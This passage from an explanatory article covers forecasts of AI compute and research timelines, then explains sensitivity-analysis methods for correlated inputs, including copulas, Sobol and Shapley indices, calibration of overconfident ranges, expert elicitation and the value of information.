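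The assumption of constant shares can also fail. The paper argues that the error would be small if training and experiments grew at similar rates, or if their shares of compute matched their returns. With a ratio of 0.95, the second condition requires almost equal shares, so it does not hold if final training runs use about a tenth of R&D compute, as the paper assumes elsewhere. The forecast therefore relies on similar growth rates. If experiment compute grows fourfold a year and training compute threefold, the error is only about 9%. If training compute stays flat, time horizons grow 46% more slowly than the proportional rule predicts. OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 while its total compute was growing, so unequal growth is a real possibility, although pretraining is only part of training.

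The most contested assumption is that experiments, not researchers, limit algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could matter much more, because their number and skill can grow far faster than those of human researchers. The model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving its own algorithms at an accelerating rate without more chips. If AI can make much more progress from the same number of experiments, a compute slowdown would matter less. We cannot tell from the historical data whether it can, because compute, staff and time horizons all grew together and AI did little of the research.

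### Where the forecasts stood in late 2026

Compute and algorithms both advanced faster than Davidson had assumed. By late 2025, his model with updated inputs gave median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s instead of 2043. When the AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025, two of its forecasters gave their own medians for the automated coder as 2030 and about 2032.

In November 2026 the project moved its forecasts much earlier. Everyone who wrote the update expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress. Their main evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one company, so most of the change came from the input for AI's effect on research.

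The project's reported cut to its forecast of AI compute in 2030 is compatible with these earlier dates, because most of the compute available in 2027 will come from chips and data centres that companies have already ordered. A slowdown after 2028, like the one in OpenAI's projections, would mainly delay milestones that AI hadn't reached by then.

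## Methods for varying inputs together

Davidson and the AI Futures Project specified correlations between their inputs, but most modellers still test one input at a time. Andrea Saltelli estimates in *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016) that 96% of the sensitivity analyses published in 2014 left most combinations of input values untested.

### What single-input tests leave out

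The best-known argument against the practice is geometric and comes from Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. Scale two inputs so that each runs from 0 to 1. Every combination of values is then a point in a square, with the central forecast in the middle. A one-at-a-time analysis tries the centre and the midpoint of each side, and all five points lie within the circle that just touches the sides. That circle covers π ÷ 4, or 79%, of the square. With three inputs, the matching sphere fills 52% of a cube. For n inputs the share is:

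π^(n/2) ÷ (2ⁿ × Γ(n/2 + 1))

If each input's range is scaled to the same length, the possible combinations of inputs form a cube. An analyst who starts at the centre and varies one input at a time tests only points within the largest ball that fits inside the cube. With k inputs, the ball fills a share π^(k/2) / (2^k Γ(k/2 + 1)) of the cube, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share is 8% with six inputs, the number in Epoch AI's forecast of model counts, and 0.25% with ten. Most of the space outside the ball is in the corners, where several inputs are extreme at once. Ten inputs give 1,024 corners, each 3.2 times as far from the centre as the farthest point the analyst tests. Saltelli and colleagues point out that even 0.25% overstates the coverage, because the tests change only one input at a time. With a low and a high value for each of ten inputs,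 plus the baseline, the analyst tests 21 points.

The argument also holds when the inputs have no fixed limits. Suppose they are independent and normally distributed, and the analyst tests each one in turn at its 5th and 95th percentiles. With two inputs, 74% of random draws land no farther from the centre than the tested points, but with ten inputs only about 1% do.

Untested combinations matter only if the forecaster can't work them out from the tested ones, so the geometry shows how much a single-input test could miss, but the actual amount depends on the model. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives a medical example in which such a test misses a lot. The output is the probability that a patient has a disease, and two of the inputs are the probabilities that two tests come back positive. Changing either input alone has little effect, but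 the output climbs steeply when both rise. Likewise, in the minimum model, doubling money added nothing until chips had doubled too.

### When single-input tests are enough

One-at-a-time analysis of six inputs takes only 13 runs, while trying every combination of five values for each input would take 15,625. The results are also easy to read, and *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics* gives a first-hand account of tornado charts going to the top management of multinational companies.

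Varying one input at a time also helps with finding errors, because if a run crashes or gives an absurd answer, the modeller knows which input caused it. Saltelli and colleagues argue that errors are a reason to vary inputs together, since a model is more likely to go wrong when many inputs change, and testers who change them all nearly always find a bug. Both points are right, and a modeller can vary all the inputs to find out whether there is a problem, then vary them one at a time to locate it.

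A single-input test also has the advantage of needing only a low and a high value for each input. The forecaster doesn't have to specify a joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of values. This is useful because forecasters rarely have good data on how inputs are correlated, and a single-input test doesn't rely on invented correlations.

*Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) describes the method as most suitable for linear models, in which effects add up. Many compute forecasts are products, which become linear when the forecaster takes logarithms. In the first training example, the bars for spending, running time and price were 0.60, 0.35 and 0.19 OOM long. If the inputs are independent, squaring the lengths, adding the squares and taking the square root gives 0.72 OOM, the width of the simulation's 90% interval. If two inputs are correlated,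 the forecaster also includes the covariance term from the shortage example, with bar lengths in place of standard deviations. A tornado chart and a table of correlations therefore contain all the information needed to simulate a product of such inputs, but not a minimum or a count above a threshold.

### Scenarios and grids

The simplest way to vary inputs together is to write a scenario, which gives every input a value that fits one story. In the shortage example, the logs of availability and price have standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.3 and a correlation of −0.6. A shortage scenario might put both inputs one standard deviation on the bad side of their medians, so that availability is a third lower and prices are 35% higher. Compute is then half its median, while in the opposite scenario, a glut, it is twice its median.

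For each scenario, the forecaster has to supply a believable story and one value per input, but no probabilities. The choice of scenarios can still imply a correlation between inputs. If the only scenarios are a glut, a central case and a shortage, price rises whenever availability falls, as if their correlation were −1. Adding a case in which chips are scarce but cheap, perhaps because long-term contracts cap the price, removes that assumption. Kozlova and Yeomans also object that readers can't tell which input made one scenario differ from another.

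A two-way grid tries every pairing of values for two inputs. This one shows compute relative to its median, with low and high at the 5th and 95th percentiles:

| | Price low (0.61) | Price central (1.00) | Price high (1.64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability low (0.52) | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Availability central (1.00) | 1.64 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Availability high (1.93) | 3.16 | 1.93 | 1.18 |

The grid doesn't require an estimate of the correlation between its two inputs, but this makes all nine cells look equally credible. With a correlation of −0.6, the corner where chips are scarce and expensive (0.32) is about 160 times as likely as the one where they are scarce and cheap (0.85). Covering every pair of ten inputs would also take 45 grids, which would still miss any effect that appears only when three inputs change together.

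### Common shocks

Inputs are often correlated because the same event moves them. A common-shock model includes that event as an extra random number. For the shortage example, measured from the medians:

log availability = −0.31 × shock + own error

log price = 0.23 × shock + own error

The shock has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and might represent how tight the memory market is. The two errors are independent, with standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.19. With these values, the shock accounts for 60% of the variance of each input, and the correlation between the inputs is −0.6. A shock of one standard deviation cuts availability by 27%, raises the price by 26% and leaves the developer with 58% of the median compute.

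To build such a model, the forecaster must name the cause, judge how far it would move each input, and decide how uncertain each input would remain if the size of the cause were known. The model needs one coefficient per input, so ten inputs need ten coefficients, compared with 45 entries in a full table of correlations. The coefficients are also easier to debate, because people can compare them with what happened in an actual shortage.

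A forecast often needs more than one shock. A forecaster who is unsure whether to expect a supply shock or a demand boom needs to include both, and their relative sizes then determine whether price and quantity are positively or negatively correlated. Shocks also don't have to follow a bell curve, since some events, such as an export ban, either happen or don't.

### Rank correlations and copulas

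Sometimes a forecaster believes that two inputs are correlated but can't name a cause. In 1982 Ronald Iman and W. J. Conover described a way to add correlation to a set of random draws without changing the distribution of any input. A simplified version for two inputs goes like this:

1. Draw 10,000 values of availability and 10,000 prices separately, from whatever distributions the forecaster has chosen.
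2. Draw 10,000 pairs of numbers from bell curves that have the target correlation. (For −0.6, draw two independent numbers u and v, and pair u with −0.6u + 0.8v.)
3. Reorder the availability values so that the largest sits next to the largest u, the next largest next to the next largest u, and so on.
4. Reorder the prices in the same way to match the other number in each pair.

The result is a rank correlation of about −0.58, the kind of link Davidson used in his simulation. The forecaster has to supply a correlation for every pair of inputs, and the correlations must be compatible with each other. If spending and chip output have a correlation of 0.8, and so do chip output and power supply, then the correlation between spending and power supply can't be below 0.28.

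A copula goes further and specifies exactly how the percentiles of the inputs go together. Matching the draws to correlated bell curves, as in the steps above, produces what statisticians call a Gaussian copula. It works well near the centre but can miss joint extremes. The table shows how often price is at its worst when availability is, at the strength of correlation in the shortage example:

| Availability is among its worst | Chance that price is equally extreme |
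|---|---|
| 5% of outcomes | 31% |
| 1% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

The chance keeps falling towards zero because when one input is extreme, the other is expected to be less extreme. If availability is 3.1 standard deviations below its median, the expected price is only 1.9 above its own median, and a price 3.1 above would still be unlikely. But a war that closed chip factories would push both inputs to their extremes at once. A Student t copula allows for such events. With the same correlation and three degrees of freedom (a setting that controls how often extremes coincide), the chance levels off at 37%.

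Choosing between copulas is mostly guesswork, because the AI chip market is only a few years old and that is too short a record to show what happens in a 1-in-100 bad year. The choice has little effect on a 90% interval for compute, but it matters more when estimating the probability that a developer will get less than a quarter of the compute it planned for.

### Models that generate the links

Equations can produce correlations that the forecaster would otherwise have to state, as the supply-and-demand model for chips did. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) applies the idea to the whole economy. In each simulated year:

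1. Investment in chips, chip factories, data centres and research adds to the stock of effective compute.
2. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do and how much AI labour is available for them.
3. Automation raises economic output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI.

A simulated planner chooses the investment that maximizes the present value of people's consumption. Expanding quickly costs extra, and energy can become a limit. If a user lowers the amount of compute that full automation requires, the returns on AI change, and so do investment, compute and output. A one-at-a-time test would treat these three as separate inputs and vary one while holding the other two fixed.

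The user has to supply the quantities behind the correlations between investment, compute and output, such as the returns on research and how well AI can replace human workers, but not the correlations themselves. Those quantities are also uncertain and may be correlated with each other. The equations can also be wrong in ways that no setting corrects. GATE leaves out training data, reduces algorithmic progress to a single number, and has one planner instead of competing companies, which makes it hard to represent a memory shortage caused by rivals outbidding each other. The planner also foresees the future perfectly unless the user turns on an optional uncertainty module, which Epoch AI expects to slow investment.

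### Bands that let the other input follow

Once the forecaster has chosen a correlation, the sensitivity bands can include it. If availability is at its 5th percentile and price stays at its median, compute is 0.52 of its median. With a correlation of −0.6, the expected log price rises by 0.6 × (0.3 ÷ 0.4), or 0.45, for each unit that log availability falls. Log availability is 0.66 below its median, so the expected log price is 0.30 above its median, which makes the price 34% higher. Compute then falls to 0.39 of its median. Because the price could still differ from this expectation, the 90% range for compute is 0.26 to 0.57 of its median.

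| Input moved between its 5th and 95th percentiles | Compute if the other input stays put | Compute if the other input follows |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 0.52 to 1.93 | 0.39 to 2.60 |
| Price | 0.61 to 1.64 | 0.41 to 2.43 |

The full 90% interval for compute is 0.36 to 2.8, so either input now appears to explain nearly all of the spread. Each conditional band includes movement in the other input, so the two bands overlap and the forecaster can't combine them by squaring and adding.

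The right column depends on the question. News of late deliveries is also evidence about the market, so someone who hears it should expect higher prices too, and 0.39 is the better estimate. But if the developer has signed a contract that caps its price, poor availability no longer raises what it pays per chip, and 0.52 is correct. Holding the other inputs fixed suits questions about a decision that changes only one input, but questions about what a piece of news implies require letting the other inputs change too.

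*Sensitivity analysis of high-dimensional models with correlated inputs* (Kardoš, Edeling and colleagues, 2025) shows that correlation can even reverse the apparent direction of an effect. In the shortage example, this happens if the correlation between availability and price is above +0.75, as it might be in a boom when suppliers expand but prices still rise. At +0.9, a price at its 95th percentile would go with about 10% more compute than the median, even though a higher price always reduces compute when availability is fixed. Kardoš and colleagues also warn that energy planners who ignore the tight correlation between oil and gas prices may underestimate the risk of power shortages.

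### Three ways to divide the variance

Bands show how far a forecast moves. Other measures divide its variance among the inputs, and the most common are the Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol:

first-order index = variance of the expected output once the input is known ÷ total variance

total index = average variance left when every other input is known ÷ total variance

The first-order index is the share of the variance that the forecaster can expect to remove by learning the value of one input. The total index is the share that would remain if the forecaster knew every input except that one.

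Shapley effects are based on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's earnings among its members. The forecaster imagines learning the inputs' true values one at a time and credits each input with the resulting reduction in the forecast's variance. An input's Shapley effect is its average credit over every possible order.

Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, derive formulas for the sum of two correlated, normally distributed inputs. The shortage example has this form in logarithms, with a total variance of 0.394. If the forecaster learns availability, the remaining variance comes from the part of price that availability doesn't predict. It is 0.09 × (1 − 0.6²) = 0.058, or 15% of the total, so learning availability removes 85%. If the forecaster learns price instead, 0.16 × (1 − 0.6²) = 0.102 remains, or 26%, so learning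 price removes 74%.

| | Availability | Price | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.85 | 0.74 | 1.59 |
| Total index | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Shapley effect | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Any of the three, if the inputs were independent | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The first-order indices add up to more than one because the inputs carry overlapping information. An analyst who learns that chips are scarce also learns that they are probably expensive, and vice versa. Each first-order index counts this shared information in full, while the total indices leave it out and so add up to less than one. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains that analysts can no longer read Sobol indices as percentages of explained variance once inputs are dependent.

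The Shapley effects split the shared part by averaging each input's share over the two possible orders. Availability's share is 0.85 if it comes first and 0.26 if it comes second, which averages to 0.56. Price's share is 0.74 if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes second, which averages to 0.44.

A forecaster deciding which input to research first should look at the first-order indices. Availability ranks first and price a close second, but price may be much easier to find out. The total indices suit a forecaster who already has good information on every other input and is deciding whether to research the last one. Shapley effects suit readers who want shares that add up to 100%.

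With a correlation of +0.6, the first-order index of price falls to 0.03, because high prices tend to come with better availability, and the two effects almost cancel. But the total index of price is 0.54, so for a forecaster who already knew availability, learning the price would still remove more than half of the original variance. An analyst who looked only at first-order indices would wrongly drop price from the model.

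Forecasters also sometimes care more about what leads to a bad outcome than about variance. Kozlova and Yeomans describe Monte Carlo filtering, in which the analyst sorts the simulated outcomes into successes and failures and compares the inputs behind each group. In the shortage example, 13.5% of the draws give less than half the median compute. In those draws, availability is typically 0.55 times its median and price is 1.5 times its median, so a typical bad outcome combines low availability with a high price.

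### Objections to Shapley effects

*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) recommends Shapley effects because an earlier extension of Sobol's approach to dependent inputs could give an input negative importance and didn't work for correlated normal distributions. Shapley effects are never negative, add up to the output's total variance, and stay the same if the analyst replaces a price with its logarithm.

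The main objection to Shapley effects is that they can credit an input the model doesn't use. Suppose the output depends only on input 1, and input 2 has a correlation of ρ with input 1. Input 2 still gets ρ² ÷ 2 of the credit. For example, if a forecast used only the price of AI chips, and an analyst added the price of phone memory with a correlation of 0.9, phone memory would get about 40% of the credit. This is consistent with Shapley's rule that a member who contributes nothing gets nothing, because "contributing" here means helping to predict the output, and phone memory prices help when the chip price is unknown.

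The credit each input gets also depends on how the forecaster lists the inputs. If the shortage model included chip price twice, once in dollars and once in euros at a fixed exchange rate, availability's share would drop from 0.56 to 0.46 and the two prices together would get 0.54. Price would seem to matter more even though the market had not changed. Compute forecasts can have this problem because forecasters choose how finely to divide quantities such as price-performance.

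Shapley effects are also hard to act on, because they don't measure how much any action would reduce the variance. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) describes each step in the calculation as a mixture of the input's own effect, its interactions and its dependence on other inputs. For example, a contract that fixed the price without affecting availability would cut the variance from 0.394 to 0.16, or by 59%, whereas the Shapley effect of price is 0.44 and its first-order index is 0.74.

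*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) proposes dividing the output's variance among the inputs in proportion to what each adds once the others are known. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, give an example where the result differs greatly from the Shapley effect. An input with a coefficient of 0.001 has a correlation of 0.9 with an important input. Its Shapley effect is 0.20, while its proportional marginal effect is 0.0000005.

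In the shortage example, proportional marginal effects give availability 0.64 and price 0.36 at any correlation between −1 and +1, the same shares as for independent inputs. The ranking is therefore very stable, but the shares can't be used to learn anything about the correlation. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) recommends calculating both measures. A large gap between them is a sign that an input gets its credit mainly through its correlation with others.

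### Recent work on dependent inputs

*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) advises modellers to choose a method first by how many times they can run the model and then by whether the inputs are dependent. Most compute forecasts can run thousands of times in seconds, so dependence is the harder issue. The number of inputs can still be a problem because Shapley effects involve every possible group of inputs, or 1,023 groups for ten inputs and 8.6 billion for the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model. Cho and Joseph reduce the work by first screening out inputs that don't help to predict the output. They also designed their measure for noisy data where nobody knows the underlying formula.

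When a model is slow to run, analysts can fit a fast approximation to a limited number of its runs. Iooss and Prieur tried this on a standard test function with three inputs. Their approximation's predictive score was 0.78 after 50 runs and 0.98 after 200, where 1 is perfect. They found that the Shapley estimates deteriorated quickly when the score was lower.

Kardoš and colleagues convert correlated inputs into independent ones so that analysts can apply the standard methods, but the converted inputs are harder to interpret. For example, one might be the part of price that availability doesn't predict. The results also depend on the order in which the inputs are converted.

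Larsen and Alexanderian (2026), in *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models*, use a general measure of statistical dependence that doesn't require independent inputs. It also accepts whole curves as inputs and outputs, which could suit compute forecasts, where the uncertain quantity is often a path of yearly spending rather than a single growth rate.

Engineers have begun to use such measures in applied work. *Estimating Decision Uncertainty from Preference Uncertainty* (2026), a study of vehicle design, relies mainly on Shapley values because its design variables come out of the same optimization and are therefore dependent. The dependence could be calculated in that study, but a compute forecaster usually has to guess it, and using a better index doesn't correct errors in the guess.

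### When the correlation is unknown

A forecaster who doesn't know the correlation can still calculate limits on the uncertainty in compute. The standard deviation of log compute ranges from 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, if availability and price have a perfect positive correlation, to 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, if they have a perfect negative one. The 90% interval could therefore extend by a factor of 1.2 to 3.2 in either direction. Knowing only that the correlation is negative or zero narrows the standard deviation to between 0.5 and 0.7, and the factor to between 2.3 and 3.2.

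These intervals assume that log compute itself follows a bell curve. If the inputs can depend on each other in any way, the 5th percentile of compute could be as low as 0.25 times the median, compared with 0.32 times when their correlation is −1.

The correlation between the inputs affects their ranking much less than it affects the width of the forecast. Availability's Shapley effect stays between 0.50 and 0.72 across all possible correlations, so availability never ranks below price. A forecaster who doesn't know the correlation could be fairly confident about which input matters more but have very little idea how wide the forecast should be.

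For a product of any number of inputs, a tornado chart on a logarithmic scale gives the limits on the width of the 90% interval. Depending on how the inputs are correlated, the interval can be as wide as all the bars added together or as narrow as the longest bar minus the others, or zero if that is negative. In the first training example, the top of the interval could be anywhere from 1.1 to 14 times the bottom, compared with 5.3 times if the inputs are independent.

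## From sensitivity results to prior widths

When one input dominates a forecast in a sensitivity test, the forecaster has to decide whether to change that input's prior width, the spread of its probability distribution before new evidence arrives. One view is that the width should reflect only the evidence about the input, and that forecasters should use sensitivity results to choose which inputs to research. The other is that forecasters should deliberately widen the priors on influential inputs, because experts are overconfident and errors in those inputs do the most harm.

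### The case for each view

Saltelli, in *Sensitivity Analysis for Importance Assessment*, calls setting research priorities one of the most common uses of sensitivity analysis. But an input's elasticity comes from the model, so it isn't evidence about the input itself. A formula that raises chip prices to the fifth power doesn't make them harder to predict. If forecasters widened the prior on every input that strongly affected the output, they would give the same chip price a narrow distribution in one model and a wide one in another.

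One reason to widen the ranges of influential inputs is that nobody has time to examine every range with equal care. If a range is too narrow, it understates the forecast's uncertainty more when the input is influential. In the shortage example without correlation, the standard deviations are 0.4 for log availability and 0.3 for log price, which gives a standard deviation of 0.50 for log compute. Increasing the standard deviation of log availability by half raises this to 0.67, while the same increase for log price raises it only to 0.60.

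But overconfidence is a reason to widen the priors on both inputs, which gives 0.75, unless experts are more overconfident about the influential one. The consequences of errors should also affect the decision rather than the probability. A regulator who fears having too few staff can plan for the 95th percentile of the model count, and widening the priors as well would count the same fear twice.

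The first view is therefore sounder, as long as the evidence about an input includes how often similar ranges have turned out wrong.

### How overconfident forecasters are

Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, studied more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns by company executives. Returns fell within the executives' 80% intervals 36% of the time. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, an interval must extend 1.28 standard deviations either way to hold 80% of outcomes, but only 0.47 to hold 36%, so the executives' intervals should have been 2.7 times as wide (1.28 ÷ 0.47). Moore and Healy report that people's 90% intervals for facts such as the length of the Nile contain the answer less than half the time, which implies by the same calculation that those intervals should be at least 2.4 times as wide.

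Professional economists do somewhat better. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) compares their squared errors with their stated variance. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times the stated variance, so the ranges should have been 1.4 to 2 times as wide. These estimates are imprecise, and for forecasts less than a year ahead the ranges were, if anything, too wide. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) gives a simpler comparison from the same survey. Across 16,559 forecasts, forecasters were 53% confident but right only 23% of the time.

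Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, turns past errors into a safety factor. The method divides each error by the standard deviation that the forecaster stated or implied. It then assumes that the true standard deviation is t times the stated one, where t varies from case to case but is never below 1:

density of t ∝ exp(−(t − 1)² ÷ 2u²), for t > 1

A larger u means more overconfidence. Shlyakhter estimates u at about 1 for physical measurements and about 3 for population and energy forecasts. At these values, a stated 90% interval contains the true value about 67% of the time for physical measurements and about 45% of the time for the forecasts. To reach 90%, the intervals would have to be 1.9 and 3.8 times as wide, respectively.

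The correction matters most for extreme outcomes. In Shlyakhter's example, setting u to 1 raises the probability that the sea will rise more than 150 cm by 2050 from about 5 in a million to 1.8%. *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994) adds that triangular distributions do even worse than bell curves because they give outliers no probability.

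Applying such factors blindly can produce absurd ranges. In the shortage example, the 90% range for the chip price extends a factor of 1.6 either way. Making it 3.8 times as wide on a logarithmic scale gives a factor of more than 6, so the range around a $30,000 estimate would run from $5,000 to $190,000. Shlyakhter concedes that a default factor ignores each study's quality, and recommends stating the factor openly so that readers can undo its effect.

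Martz (1984), in *On Broadening Failure Rate Distributions in PRA Uncertainty Analyses*, found that blanket widening of distributions had gone too far in nuclear safety studies. Analysts commonly treated experts' 5th and 95th percentiles as the 20th and 80th, which makes a distribution about twice as wide. In one case, the data justified widening by a factor of at most 1.4, which is equivalent to treating those percentiles as the 12th and 88th.

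Past errors may also be a poor guide to future ones. Sherwin et al. (2018) raise this question about US energy projections, noting that the gap between the official low and high oil price scenarios began to widen substantially in 2006. Applying a safety factor from the earlier scenarios to the later ones could correct for the same overconfidence twice.

Compute forecasts have only a short track record. Companies have disclosed figures for three of Epoch AI's chip counts, those for Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper chips and Amazon's Trainium2. If each estimate had a 90% interval of a factor of 1.5 either way, the errors were 0.7, 0.3 and 2.4 times the standard deviation implied by that interval. Their root mean square is 1.4, which suggests making the ranges 1.4 times as wide. But with only three errors, the 90% interval for this factor runs from 0.9 to 4.2. Even that assumes the errors are independent,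 and the two Nvidia errors are not.

Widening a range equally in both directions also leaves any bias in place. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), AI progressed faster over the previous 18 months than most forecasters expected. The errors varied in size. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath mathematics test was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%, but the forecast for the cybersecurity test Cybench was 20 percentage points too low. Compute forecasts have missed in both directions. The superforecasters' figure for training spending was far too low, while Epoch AI's median count of models above 10²⁶ FLOP looks too high. A forecaster should therefore calculate the average error first, shift the median if there is a clear bias, and use only the remaining spread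 to set the width.

### Testing both views on a widened range

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning lowered the bottom of their range for the largest model share (LMS) from 0.10 to 0.05 because low values strongly affect the forecast.

On the first view, that reason is not enough, but the past data would have supported a lower floor anyway. The lowest LMS in the seven usable years was about 0.10, in 2024. If the next value is equally likely to rank anywhere among the eight, it has a 12.5% chance of being the lowest. A uniform distribution from 0.05 to 0.50 gives an 11% chance of a value below 0.10. The lognormal distribution that Kumar and Manning used for 2025 to 2028 gives about 20%, which is reasonable if more companies start training very large models, as they expected.

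Lowering only one end of the range also moved its midpoint on a logarithmic scale from 0.22 to 0.16, which raises the central forecast in the simplified version of Kumar and Manning's model from 124 models to 158. A forecaster who only wants to express more doubt should extend both ends by the same factor. The retrodiction for 2020–2023 can't show whether the lower floor was needed, because the lowest LMS they cite for those years is 0.15.

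### How a narrow range hides an important input

Kumar and Manning also kept a narrow range for the allocation gradient, k. They sampled it from 0.9 to 1.1 to match past values, although they knew their data missed many small models. The next table uses the simplified version, with each change starting in 2025.

| Input | Elasticity | Range tried | Models by end of 2028 | Models if the input varies by a factor of 1.25 either way |
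|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMS | −0.7 | 0.05 to 0.50 | 361 to 74 | 192 to 140 |
| k | −1.6 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 195 to 141 | 237 to 117 |
| Yearly growth in training compute | 0.4 | 20% either way | 149 to 176 | 149 to 179 |

Over the ranges that Kumar and Manning used, varying LMS changes the count by a factor of 4.9, while varying k changes it by a factor of only 1.4. When each input is varied by the same factor, k has the largest effect. Their appendix test of lower k values showed this influence, but a forecaster who tested only the baseline range would have concluded that k hardly mattered and left it unchanged.

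Using sensitivity results to decide which ranges to re-examine is circular, because the results depend on the ranges tried. An input with too narrow a range looks unimportant, so nobody re-examines it, and its range stays narrow. Epoch AI faced the same risk when it ranked hardware and training time low because it had given them narrower ranges than investment. It also asked 13 staff members for forecasts to check its inputs, but only about investment and the number of models near the largest run, not hardware or training time.

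The ranking of inputs can change even when their ranges look reasonable. In *Sensitivity analysis of a sensitivity analysis*, Paleari and Confalonieri (2016) re-estimated the input distributions of a rice-growing model many times to imitate the effect of drawing on different literature. The two most important inputs swapped places in 22% of cases. In *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, Hart and Gremaud (2018) found that an input ranked first in a pollution model could drop to fifth when they altered the distributions within the original ranges. Their method reweights existing model runs, so it takes almost no extra computing. But it can't test values outside the original range, so they suggest starting with a wide one.

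The remedy is to report each input's elasticity and the width of its prior separately, and to retest the model by varying every input by the same factor. This test shows how the model responds to each input, but it doesn't show how far the input could really move. If k has a large effect, the forecaster should look for evidence on k rather than automatically give it a wide range.

### Wider inputs or correlated inputs

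A forecaster whose past forecasts were too narrow may be tempted to widen every input. In the shortage example, treating availability and price as independent and widening both by 26% gives log compute the same spread as the correlation of −0.6, so a record of past errors in total compute could not tell the two apart. The answers differ as soon as the forecaster learns one input or uses the inputs for another forecast:

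| | Both inputs 26% wider, independent | Original widths, correlation −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of log compute | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Median compute if availability is a third lower than expected | 0.67 of the original | 0.56 |
| 90% range for compute in that case | 0.36 to 1.25 | 0.38 to 0.83 |
| Standard deviation of log total chip spending | 0.63 | 0.33 |

With the wider independent inputs, a developer who learned that chips were scarce would still see a fair chance of getting more compute than originally expected, because the model would not link scarcity to high prices. (As in the earlier example, the last row replaces availability with the quantity sold.)

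### Asking experts for widths and correlations

Where data are scarce, forecasters have to rely on expert judgment, and a fixed procedure makes that judgment easier to check. Idaho National Laboratory wrote such a procedure for the US nuclear regulator, which had previously asked experts informally about failure rates and human error.

For each input, experts can give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is then ln(95th ÷ 5th) ÷ 3.29. The experts should answer before they see which inputs dominate, or they may adjust their ranges to protect a forecast they already believe. If the forecaster gives all the experts equal weight, the combined distribution has this variance:

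combined variance = average of the experts' variances + variance of their means

Suppose two experts each give log price a standard deviation of 0.3, but one's median price is 50% higher than the other's. Averaging their probability distributions with equal weight gives a standard deviation of 0.36. Averaging their percentiles instead would give 0.30, which leaves out the disagreement between their medians.

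Few people can state a correlation directly, but they can answer a conditional question. If availability turned out a third lower than expected, what price would they expect? An expert who says 20% higher has implied:

ρ = (0.18 ÷ 0.3) ÷ (−0.41 ÷ 0.4) = −0.6

The numerator is the change in log price, measured in standard deviations, and the denominator is the same measure for availability. As a cross-check, the forecaster can ask the expert how likely the price is to be above its median when availability is below its median. For jointly normal variables with a correlation of −0.6, the answer should be 0.5 + arcsin(0.6) ÷ π, or about 70%. An expert who says 95% has given inconsistent answers and should reconsider both.

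AI systems could join such panels. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI forecasters, but not by a statistically significant margin. A team of all 274 AI forecasters did much worse, so choosing AI panelists by their track record would be important. The results don't show whether AI systems give wide enough ranges or estimate correlations well.

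### Deciding what to research

Sensitivity results are most useful for deciding what to find out next. Saltelli ranks inputs by their first-order indices, assuming that every input takes the same effort to research. Saltelli also describes how to find the smallest set of inputs that, once known, brings the variance below a target. To get the standard deviation of log compute below 0.25 in the shortage example, the forecaster has to learn only availability if the correlation between the two inputs is −0.6, but both inputs if they are independent.

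Variance does not measure what the information is worth. In decision theory, the value of learning an input X is:

average over X of the best expected result once X is known − best expected result now

Suppose that getting less than half the median compute would cost a developer $100 million, and that a $20 million reserve contract would prevent the loss. With a correlation of −0.6, the chance of such a shortfall is 13.5%, so the expected loss is $13.5 million and the contract isn't worth buying. It becomes worth buying if new information raises the chance above 20%. These are the values of perfect information:

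| Correlation | Learning availability | Learning price | Learning both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | $8.0 million | $6.9 million | $10.8 million |
| 0 | $3.1 million | $1.4 million | $6.6 million |

Because price and availability are correlated, the values of learning each one separately overlap, as their first-order indices do. Someone who already knows availability should therefore pay at most $2.8 million to learn the price. A developer who wrongly assumed the two were independent would value price research on its own at about a fifth of its true worth. These figures are upper limits because real research gives imperfect answers.

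### Checking how much the prior matters

Once new data arrive, the forecaster can test whether the choice of prior width still matters. Suppose the prior for log price has a standard deviation of s, and a new estimate of it has an error of e. If both follow bell curves, the updated mean gives the new estimate this weight:

w = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

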